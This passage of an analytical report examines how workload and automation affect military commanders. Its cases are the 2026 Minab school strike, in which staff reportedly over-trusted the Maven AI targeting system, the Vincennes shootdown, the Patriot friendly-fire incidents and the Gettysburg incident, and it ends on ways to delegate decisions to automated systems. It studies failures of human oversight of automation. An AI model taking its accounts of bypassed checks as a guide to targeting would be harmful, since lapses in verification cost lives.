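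The pilot flew to a spot near the vessel and set the aircraft to circle. The batteries ran out and the link was lost. Nobody had set the emergency mission to return the aircraft to the launch crew, so it kept circling for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. The investigators concluded that the crew could have saved it at any point before the batteries ran out.

The board blamed both the pilot and the supervisor. The pilot was inexperienced, knew the electrical system poorly and had performed below average in a training simulation. The supervisor was an evaluator pilot but failed to follow the checklist correctly and focused on a crash landing too soon. The investigators found that the supervisor gave "excessive advice and direction".

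Given the mistaken calculation, the pilot might well have lost the aircraft even without any advice. But the supervisor was in a good position to catch the mistake and instead gave the pilot new tasks. The supervisor was also the only person speaking to the launch crew and the air operations centre. This could have helped by keeping outside calls away from the pilot, but it meant that the launch crew and the centre, who might have questioned the supervisor's confused account of the fault, heard only that account.

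This accident was nearly the reverse of automation complacency. The aircraft could have flown itself back, but the crew never gave it the instruction.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

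US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region, carried out the strike. The Pentagon has still not released its investigation. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported in October that officials meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Accounts of the decisions inside Central Command therefore come mostly from anonymous officials.

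Publicly available commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said it had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. They also determined that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles did not simply miss the base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. A senior administration official told the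 Los Angeles Times that the United States does not target civilians.

Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times how the school got onto the target list. They said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began, according to CNN's sources, cited by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). The analysts could not update every record in time, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed to pose the most immediate threat to US forces. They left fixed sites for later, and many records were still out of date when the attack began.

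Checking launchers before buildings is defensible, because a launcher's recorded position may be wrong within an hour and a building doesn't move. But a building's use can change, and a ranking by threat to US forces leaves out the Iranian civilians who were most at risk if that change was missed.

The old intelligence came from the Pentagon's Modernized Integrated Database and from MARS, the AI-powered system that will eventually replace it, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The targeting systems apparently included warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to two sources cited in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The same sources said that bypassing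 the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school.

A commander is likely to look more closely at a record with a warning when only one record in 100 has one. If a large share of the list carries the same warning, checking every flagged record means missing the deadline, and commanders may come to see the warning as an obstacle rather than as information about a particular building. Public accounts do not establish whether the officer who approved the Minab target saw a warning on that record. The main problem was the pressure or the officer's judgement if the officer saw a warning and went ahead, but the software or the procedure if no warning appeared on the officer's screen.

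Haste also can't fully explain the mistake, because the record was wrong years before the rush began. A letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites press reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, and recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. According to the same reports, staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) has asked the Pentagon what procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and how a concern leads to a new review.

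The rush to war therefore seems to have removed the last chance to catch an old error. More time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to look at recent images or find the analyst's note. Reviewers who only rechecked the same database entry would probably have approved the target again.

### What Central Command expected of Maven

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff manage targets. The school's site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

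In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. In principle, staff could have spent the saved hours checking the records, but an order for more targets in less time would use up those hours.

Officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not say why the staff expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no sign that its software failed. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that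 users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

If these accounts are right, some staff had in effect delegated a check to software that was not doing it. This is more dangerous than a known gap in the process, because people who think the software has checked a record have no reason to check it themselves.

The role of AI in the strike is still disputed. The Pentagon reportedly concluded internally that human error, not the technology, caused the misidentification. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* questions whether human error can be separated from the technology, since targeting software shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions. Both positions have some merit. The false entry came from a database that people had failed to correct, and the public evidence does not show that Maven malfunctioned.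 But a tool that turns an old record into a recommendation within minutes can make the record look more thoroughly checked than it is.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions have already caught some anomalies.

### Fewer people to check

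Pressure from superiors began to affect staffing a year before the strike. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme.

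By April 2026, the Secretary had still not announced a decision on these proposals, but much of the programme had already stopped. Superiors can thus remove a check without ordering anyone to stop doing it. The department ended funding for a system to manage data on civilian harm, and many of the specialists left or moved to other work. An official at one of the military's major commands told the inspectors that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Another official said the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

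Some of the cuts are on the public record. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the centre, which advises commands on civilian harm, shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The department calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, but it is closer to four-fifths.

People who spoke to reporters said Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. ProPublica reported that the command later refilled a handful of the posts, according to Straight Arrow News.

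These specialists map where civilians are, estimate how many are near a target and suggest less risky ways to attack it. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to officials involved in the investigation. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

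It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. A specialist who compared the record with a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing the football pitch. But one person can't do that for 1,000 targets in a few days, and even the old team of ten would have had to choose which ones to examine. The annual report lists the centre's training courses, exercises and studies but not the number of targeting errors its staff caught, so the Pentagon cannot say how much protection it lost.

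Officials on the Joint Staff and at the major commands told the inspectors that the cuts also increase the risk to US personnel and to the success of missions. This makes sense because when a specialist leaves, the work either stops or goes to someone who is already busy.

### When superiors reduce the load

Superiors also catch errors, add staff and stop attacks. A second reviewer can be very valuable if their mistakes are independent of the commander's. If a commander misses 20% of serious errors and a superior misses half of those, only 10% get through. But if both rely on the same false database entry, the second review may catch nothing. In the MQ-9 accident, a second experienced person looked at the problem and also got it wrong.

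During an earlier operation, Poseidon Archer, Central Command added an independent red team, whose job is to challenge plans, and analysts of the civilian environment to its targeting process. The Department of War mentions this among the practices the commands shared with each other in 2025. A red team gives a commander some extra work, because someone has to answer its objections, but those objections are about possible errors.

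Better tools can help too. The civilian protection centre tested an AI assistant in a US Army exercise, where it cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97%, so a 100-minute task would take three minutes. The department does not say how accurate the faster validation was. If superiors respond by asking for 30 times as many validations, the staff will be as busy as before and much more dependent on the assistant.

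The surest way for a superior to reduce the pressure on a commander is to ask for less. Central Command wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so delaying the attack on missile launchers might have led to American or allied deaths. The case for speed is weaker for a fixed building with a ten-year-old record. A superior could have postponed strikes on such targets until someone had looked at a recent image, though the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the target list and some planners would have objected.

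Extra people help most if they arrive early. A second officer who takes over the radio before a mission frees the commander's attention immediately, but one who joins during an emergency first needs a briefing from the commander. Updating a superior also takes the commander's attention, so a superior who wants regular news can agree on reporting times in advance or read the mission log, without interrupting the commander in between.

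When something goes wrong, a superior can help by taking over outside calls, asking which checklist the crew is following, or reading it aloud while the pilot works. If the superior instead orders a particular manoeuvre, the pilot has to carry it out, work out whether it fits the fault, and perhaps argue with someone of higher rank, while the original problem remains unsolved. A direct order to stop is worth the interruption if the superior has seen a danger that the crew has missed. An order to stop firing is also quick to understand and leaves time for a further check, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed.

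## What happened when air-defence commanders had minutes to check an identification?

Unlike the officers who approved the Minab strike, a captain who thinks an aircraft is about to attack the ship may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Under this kind of time pressure, US air-defence crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet in 2003, and another American jet in 2024. Some of these crews had the correct information on a screen within reach, while others had little information that would have corrected their mistake.

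### From radar track to firing decision

Identification starts with a radar track, which gives an aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude but often not its type. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner, radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

The crew then requests the aircraft's identity with a radio signal, and its transponder automatically replies with a code. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* calls such systems "cooperative" because they work only if the aircraft replies. Some IFF modes are military, but both civilian and military aircraft use mode III, so a mode III reply does not rule out a fighter.

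A reply in a friendly force's secret code is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft's transponder may be broken, or the ship's equipment may have failed to send the query or receive the reply.

Modern forces also share a data link. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that a US Navy jet with Link 16 regularly sends its position and identity to other units' screens without the pilot saying anything.

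People have to compare the track with flight schedules and air routes, listen for a fighter's radar, call the aircraft by radio, and attach a label such as "friendly" or "unknown". The commander then decides whether to fire under the rules of engagement. These checks are less independent than they look, because a wrong label appears on everyone's screen and later evidence may seem to confirm it.

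### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and crew testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

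| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | Firing at gunboats, as it had been for four minutes; an operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Starting radio warnings; firing at another group of boats |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An operator reports a military code and another labels the aircraft "F-14"; a gun jams |
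| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain tells his superior that he intends to fire at 20 miles; the ship turns hard at 30 knots; an officer suggests that the aircraft is an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | The captain orders two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

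All 290 people on board died. The tapes show a normal flight that stayed in its assigned air corridor, climbed throughout and sent only a civilian code. The ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter and wrongly believed it was descending.

The airliner was mistaken for a fighter because of a setting on the IFF equipment. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator that read replies from a chosen distance, and that distance did not change as the aircraft moved. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the indicator kept reading replies from around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the military code it picked up probably came from an aircraft on the ground there. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a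 possible F-14, and the label appeared on the large screen.

The tactical information coordinator, who helped keep the air picture up to date, interrogated the aircraft again and got only a civilian code, but still believed it was an F-14. In the last half-minute before the order to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's console would have shown it climbing.

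Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have misread the console, or called out decreasing distances that others took for altitudes. A Navy medical team instead proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. A clearer display might prevent a misreading, but someone who is already certain of an attack may need another person to object.

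Captain Rogers had little attention for objections. He learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also fighting the gunboats, commanding a second warship and taking control of a third. Meanwhile, his crew tracked an Iranian patrol plane and swung the ship around to keep its one working gun pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and equipment onto the floor of the combat information centre. When the officer suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him and the engagement continued.

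The screens made checking harder because the four large displays in front of the senior officers could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a small text read-out at each console. Rogers did not normally use the read-out because his operators were better trained to read it. He kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on the air-warfare officer beside him.

That officer was handling air defence for the whole force and for the ship, as well as radio reports on both battles. He passed on a report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the read-out in front of him. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown it was climbing.

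Rogers had put his best air-defence officer in this position when he reorganised the watch for the Persian Gulf. An inexperienced officer who had not finished qualifying took over as anti-air warfare coordinator, a post that would normally have provided a second check. A different coordinator, the one who wrongly reported the descent, thought the inexperienced officer was a weak leader and began to take charge.

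The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, which also made it seem more likely to be hostile. Its pilot was busy too, climbing out of the airport and talking to air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. Vincennes addressed its warnings to an aircraft at a particular course and speed, so a pilot who heard them would still have had to work out which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's transponder code.

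Experience probably made the Vincennes crew more suspicious. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times and commercial aircraft only twice, but those figures covered only aircraft that had already worried a crew. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, and Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. Several people on board regularly consulted the schedule, and the identification supervisor looked at it when Flight 655 first appeared.

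Some of the crew of the frigate USS Sides, eighteen miles away, thought the aircraft was an airliner. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because it would not pass close by and was not emitting a fighter's radar signal. The published timeline records no message passing this assessment to Vincennes.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistakes changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably did not. He argued that the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that an attacker could use a civilian code or approach at that altitude. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

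A civilian code, a steady climb, an air corridor and a late scheduled flight together fit an airliner well, though Crowe is right that no single cue proved the aircraft was harmless. Rogers listed the military code and the reported descent among his reasons for firing. He had already held fire at 20 miles because the electronic evidence did not support an attack, so correct information might well have persuaded him to wait again.

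The ship's own actions may have added to the crew's workload. The crew said in its warnings that the ship was in international waters, but *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by ADST, a US diplomatic history association, places it in Iranian waters, pursuing the gunboats. Afterwards, the Pentagon announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

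### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes how crews used the automatic mode during the invasion of Iraq.

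The designers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing would have been friendly. Patriot covered much lower airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights there, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot defended.

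With these numbers, even a rare misidentification is dangerous. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly jets. That is about one jet for every 20,000 flights, but two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that trusts the system because it almost never mislabels an aircraft will therefore trust it too much when it recommends firing.

The shootdowns killed three aircrew in March and April 2003, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In the first, a battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot crews had no general air-defence role in the war, but they could fire at such a missile to defend themselves. An IFF reply might have exposed the mistake, but the Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode performed "very poorly" in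 the war, as it had in many training exercises.

The second shootdown destroyed a US Navy F-18. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board gives clock times, but Hawley sets out the order of events:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone took a second look and made the launchers ready.
2. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
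3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them.
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
5. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found the F-18.

The safeguard failed because the order meant to follow the second look also removed the last barrier to firing. The director had not checked which mode the batteries were in, and nobody had confirmed that the track was real. There was also a chance to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so, but Hawley considers that judgement hindsight.

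Public accounts do not describe what else the director was doing, but they show that a battery had little help. The Defense Science Board found that major air-defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters. In another incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

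The Army had also trained its crews to trust the software and, after the 1991 Gulf War, had reduced their training and experience level. Hawley says that training before the 2003 war emphasised set drills and certification. A soldier could pass by following the procedure without learning when the computer was likely to be wrong.

Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the official rules on human control. He is not sure what training would be adequate for a job that an Army general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

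The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, along with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley's findings suggest that more control will achieve little without the training.

Hawley has a stake in this argument because he warned about Patriot's automation in a 1992 paper and believes events proved him right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the system's largely automatic operation. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Even so, similar mistakes were still occurring in tests as of 2017, especially when events departed from the script.

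### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in December 2024. It was the first ship of its class to complete a major modernisation, which included better air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. On the night of 21 December GMT (22 December local time), the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier.

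The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The times below come from that investigation, as Air Force Times reports them, and all appear to be in GMT. Some of the other details come from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Time | State of the equipment | What people were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Previous weeks | IFF and Link 16 fail repeatedly | Crews do not report the faults properly to their superiors |
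| About 17:00 | Faults remain | The strike group attacks Houthi targets in Yemen; Gettysburg had no part in planning the mission |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and the strike group reassigns some jets to air defence; Gettysburg's captain calls his superiors with concerns |
| Shortly before 23:25 | The cruiser limits its radar coverage while a helicopter lands; a radar aircraft overhead also has problems | Gettysburg's watch team believes all friendly aircraft are back on the carrier |
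| 23:25 to 23:26 | The ship's team has labelled two friendly jets "unknown" and then taken them for missiles | Gettysburg fires at both; a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Next few minutes | A friendly marking is visible on one of the supposed missiles | For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Task & Purpose reports that Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

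The most damaging fault was in the IFF system that should have identified the jets. It was not working, but the watch team thought it was, so they had no reason to discount the lack of replies from the jets.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that working IFF equipment gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, broken equipment gets one from only half, and missiles never reply. If a friendly jet and a missile seemed equally likely beforehand, getting no reply makes a missile 100 times as likely as a friendly jet when the equipment works, but only twice as likely when it is broken. A captain who does not know the equipment is broken could therefore be nearly certain of an attack when there is a one-in-three chance that the aircraft is friendly.

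Other checks could still have caught the mistake. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly. The carrier's crew knew which aircraft were still in the air, so a call to the carrier could have disproved the belief that all of them had landed. At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile, but Gettysburg was already firing.

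Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. People who seldom work together are less likely to know who is normally silent or whom to ask about a missing aircraft. That night's air-defence plan had not reached every unit, and some messages from the returning jets went unanswered.

Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. But many of the crew had the same false picture of the situation. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training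 for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, people up and down the chain of command missed warning signs or relied too much on the ship's technology.

Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, according to TWZ. Better communication might have protected the second jet, but the two shots came within about a minute of each other, so a call would have had to reach the right person in seconds. Reporting the IFF fault the day before would have given the crew far more time to adapt.

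Navy officials told TWZ that IFF software problems also affected other warships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

### Would a rested commander have got it right?

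Task load mattered most on Vincennes. The air-warfare officer's console showed the correct altitude, the computer held the correct transponder code, and someone in the room had already suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. Rogers or the officer beside him would probably have checked this information if they had had nothing else to do.

The gunboats distracted the crew, but they also made an air attack seem plausible, since Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. Without them, the captain would have had more time to check and less reason to suspect an attack. The investigation therefore cannot establish how much of the error was due to overload and how much to expectation. Even a rested captain would have had the false F-14 label in front of him.

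The Patriot cases offer much less evidence that load was to blame. Even a well-rested crew that the Army had taught to trust the computer would probably have fired at the Tornado. The F-18 case is less clear. Hawley says that the tactical director either did not know that the batteries would fire or forgot in the rush. More time would have helped only if the director had forgotten.

Gettysburg falls somewhere in between. The broken equipment, the unreported faults and the lack of joint practice predated the captain's busy evening. A rested captain still would not have known that the IFF was down, but he might have been more likely to ask whether every jet had landed. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found physiological and psychological factors may have impaired the watch team's understanding, but public accounts include no measurement of anyone's workload. The redactions make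 this ranking tentative.

The Gettysburg team also shows a limit of the idea of automation complacency, because people can adjust how much they check a system to match its error rate only if someone tells them the system has started to fail.

### When the missile is real

Captains also have reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987, Iraq hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the US military then made clear to commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. Rogers's crew had also heard warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend. On the night Gettysburg fired at the jets, the strike group shot down two real anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

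A simple calculation shows why no single standard of certainty suits every case. Let *M* be the expected deaths if the crew does not fire at a real attacker, and *W* the deaths if it fires at a harmless aircraft. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if the probability of a real attack is greater than:

*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

Suppose a real attack would kill 40 sailors on average. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet with two people on board, firing reduces expected deaths when the chance of a real attack is above 2 ÷ 42, or about 5%. If it is an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 290 ÷ 330, or about 88%. This calculation leaves out the law, the loss of the ship and any chance that the other defences will work, but it suggests that Gettysburg's captain could defensibly have fired on weaker evidence than Rogers needed, provided he had an honest estimate of the odds.

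Commanders often have time to check an identification before firing. Reading an altitude from a console takes about five seconds, and at 380 knots Flight 655 covered about half a mile in that time. Rogers had already let it come ten miles closer than he first planned. One more check would have added little risk, but someone had to think of it while the guns were firing.

Sometimes even a short check takes too long. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because people could not keep up if they had to authorise every shot. He also warns that operators can trust the system too little and stop it from acting when action is needed.

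After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley says a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. The batteries had no more Iraqi missiles to engage, so nobody found out whether permission would have come in time.

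## Which decisions should a loaded commander hand to an automated system?

After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force protected its pilots by adding a human decision before any Patriot launch. Delegation instead gives an automated system authority to make a class of decisions within stated limits. The best reason to delegate is overload. If two minutes will pass before a commander can review a new route, software that changes course by itself may save the aircraft. But judging whether to trust the software also takes attention, and a saturated commander has little chance to ask whether its data are current or whether its designers foresaw the situation. Overload is therefore a bad time to decide whether to delegate, even though delegation would help most then.

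Commanders therefore need to make most delegation decisions before the mission. They can share a decision with a machine in four main ways, and each leaves them some work.

### Four arrangements and how they fail

A commander who must approve each action still has to do all the checking. When saturated, the commander may answer too late or clear the queue by approving everything. If headquarters presses for faster answers, a commander who was answering late is likely to start approving everything instead.

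If the software acts unless the commander objects, the commander still has to notice each announcement, check it and object in time. If the software allows 30 seconds, as in the four-drone experiment, and a check takes 20, the commander has to start checking within ten seconds. Suppose the commander from the ten-minute example always finishes the current task first, and task times follow the exponential distribution. The commander will then start too late for 48% of announcements before headquarters starts calling, and for 68% afterwards.

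If the commander sets limits beforehand, the machine needs little attention while those limits fit the situation, but the commander still has to notice when they no longer do. For example, a commander might let drones attack vehicles in a valley that is empty of civilians at dawn. If refugees are driving through it by ten o'clock, the drones could attack them without exceeding their limits. An expiry time reduces this danger because the drones' authority to attack ends even if the commander is too busy to revoke it.

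Adaptive automation takes over tasks as the commander's workload rises and hands them back as it falls. The commander has to keep track of which tasks the system is doing and catch up on each one it hands back. The system may take over too late or when the commander does not expect it. It also has the most authority when the commander is least able to monitor it.

### Authorisation in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) compares limits set in advance to advance care directives, in which patients decide on medical treatment in case they later cannot choose. An "advance control directive" would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do later. Before signing one, commanders would work with the system in development, simulation and exercises until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets.

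People struggle to supervise machines in real time when a machine acts too fast, when it acts so slowly that their attention drifts, or when many machines act at once. Devitt suggests simulating these situations and changing the speed. Commanders could slow down a cyber defence to work through each decision, or speed up a long undersea patrol to stay attentive. They could also run a simulated swarm through many different dangers and use the results to decide what it may do. Simulation gives them time for careful reasoning, which training cannot speed up as it does a practised reaction.

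The medical comparison is weak in one respect, because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible only if they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences of their decision, so a directive cannot make a commander responsible for an event that nobody could have anticipated. Such events are common in war. Devitt proposes a method for writing directives but leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to the people who write them.

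### Experiments on adaptive automation

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which each participant supervised a drone and a ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets that the drone found, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles and answered messages. They also had to notice when icons changed on a map, a task that measured their situational awareness throughout the mission.

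The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, participants did everything by hand. In the second, software took over target identification at a fixed point in the mission. In the third, it took over only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes. The researchers tested each condition with an easier and a harder communications task.

Before the takeover point, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Afterwards, participants noticed significantly more changes with either kind of automation than with none, and noticed the most with the adaptive kind. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. Participants rated their workload lower with either kind of automation than with none.

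This is encouraging, especially because the adaptive software helped only people who had fallen behind. But the study used the icon changes both to trigger the help and to measure its success, so the answers about enemy units are more independent evidence. The reported benefits also concern awareness of the map, and do not show whether participants would have caught a target that the software misidentified.

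Timing also mattered in an earlier experiment, in which software advised military air traffic controllers on how aircraft should descend. The controllers' pupil size and heart-rate variability indicated a lower workload when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or appeared only in light traffic. An aid that is always on can add work, because the person has to read and judge its advice even when they don't need it.

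In the field, the main difficulty is detecting overload soon enough. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to respond. If an icon changes every 20 seconds and the software checks how many of the last ten changes the commander noticed, it needs 200 seconds of data, nearly half the seven minutes between Flight 655's takeoff and its destruction. Ten changes also give only a rough estimate. If the software helps only when the score falls below 50%, a commander who notices 40% of changes on average would score too high to get help 37% of the time.

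Physiological signals respond faster, but the DARPA swarm exercise lost some of its noise and speech data, which suggests that such measurements are fragile in the field. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating the load on a submarine's crew from data the vessel already records, so no one has to wear a sensor. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load. The software would then handle more low-value cyber alerts itself and show the operator only the riskiest. The researchers have not tested the design, and they call the link between these data and the quality of human review a hypothesis.

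Letting the commander choose when to hand over a task avoids surprises, but making that choice adds work at a busy time. The crew of a US Army helicopter with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate can make part of the choice before the mission by setting the conditions for automation. This combines adaptive automation with limits fixed in advance. It is probably the most practical approach for a mission commander, but it works only for events the crew anticipated.

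### When is a check worth making?

A commander's check has value only if it can catch something. Let *p* be the chance that the software's proposal is wrong in the current conditions, *d* the chance that the check would catch a wrong proposal, and *H* the harm if a wrong proposal goes ahead. Let *C* be the cost of checking, which includes delay, correct proposals that the commander rejects by mistake, and harm from other tasks that have to wait. The check is worth making if:

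*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Overload lowers *d*, because a rushed commander catches less, and raises *C*, because more tasks are waiting. Many checks therefore stop being worthwhile. But overload does not reduce *p* × *H*, the expected harm from acting without a check. If *B* is the benefit of acting on a correct proposal, acting unchecked is better than doing nothing only if:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

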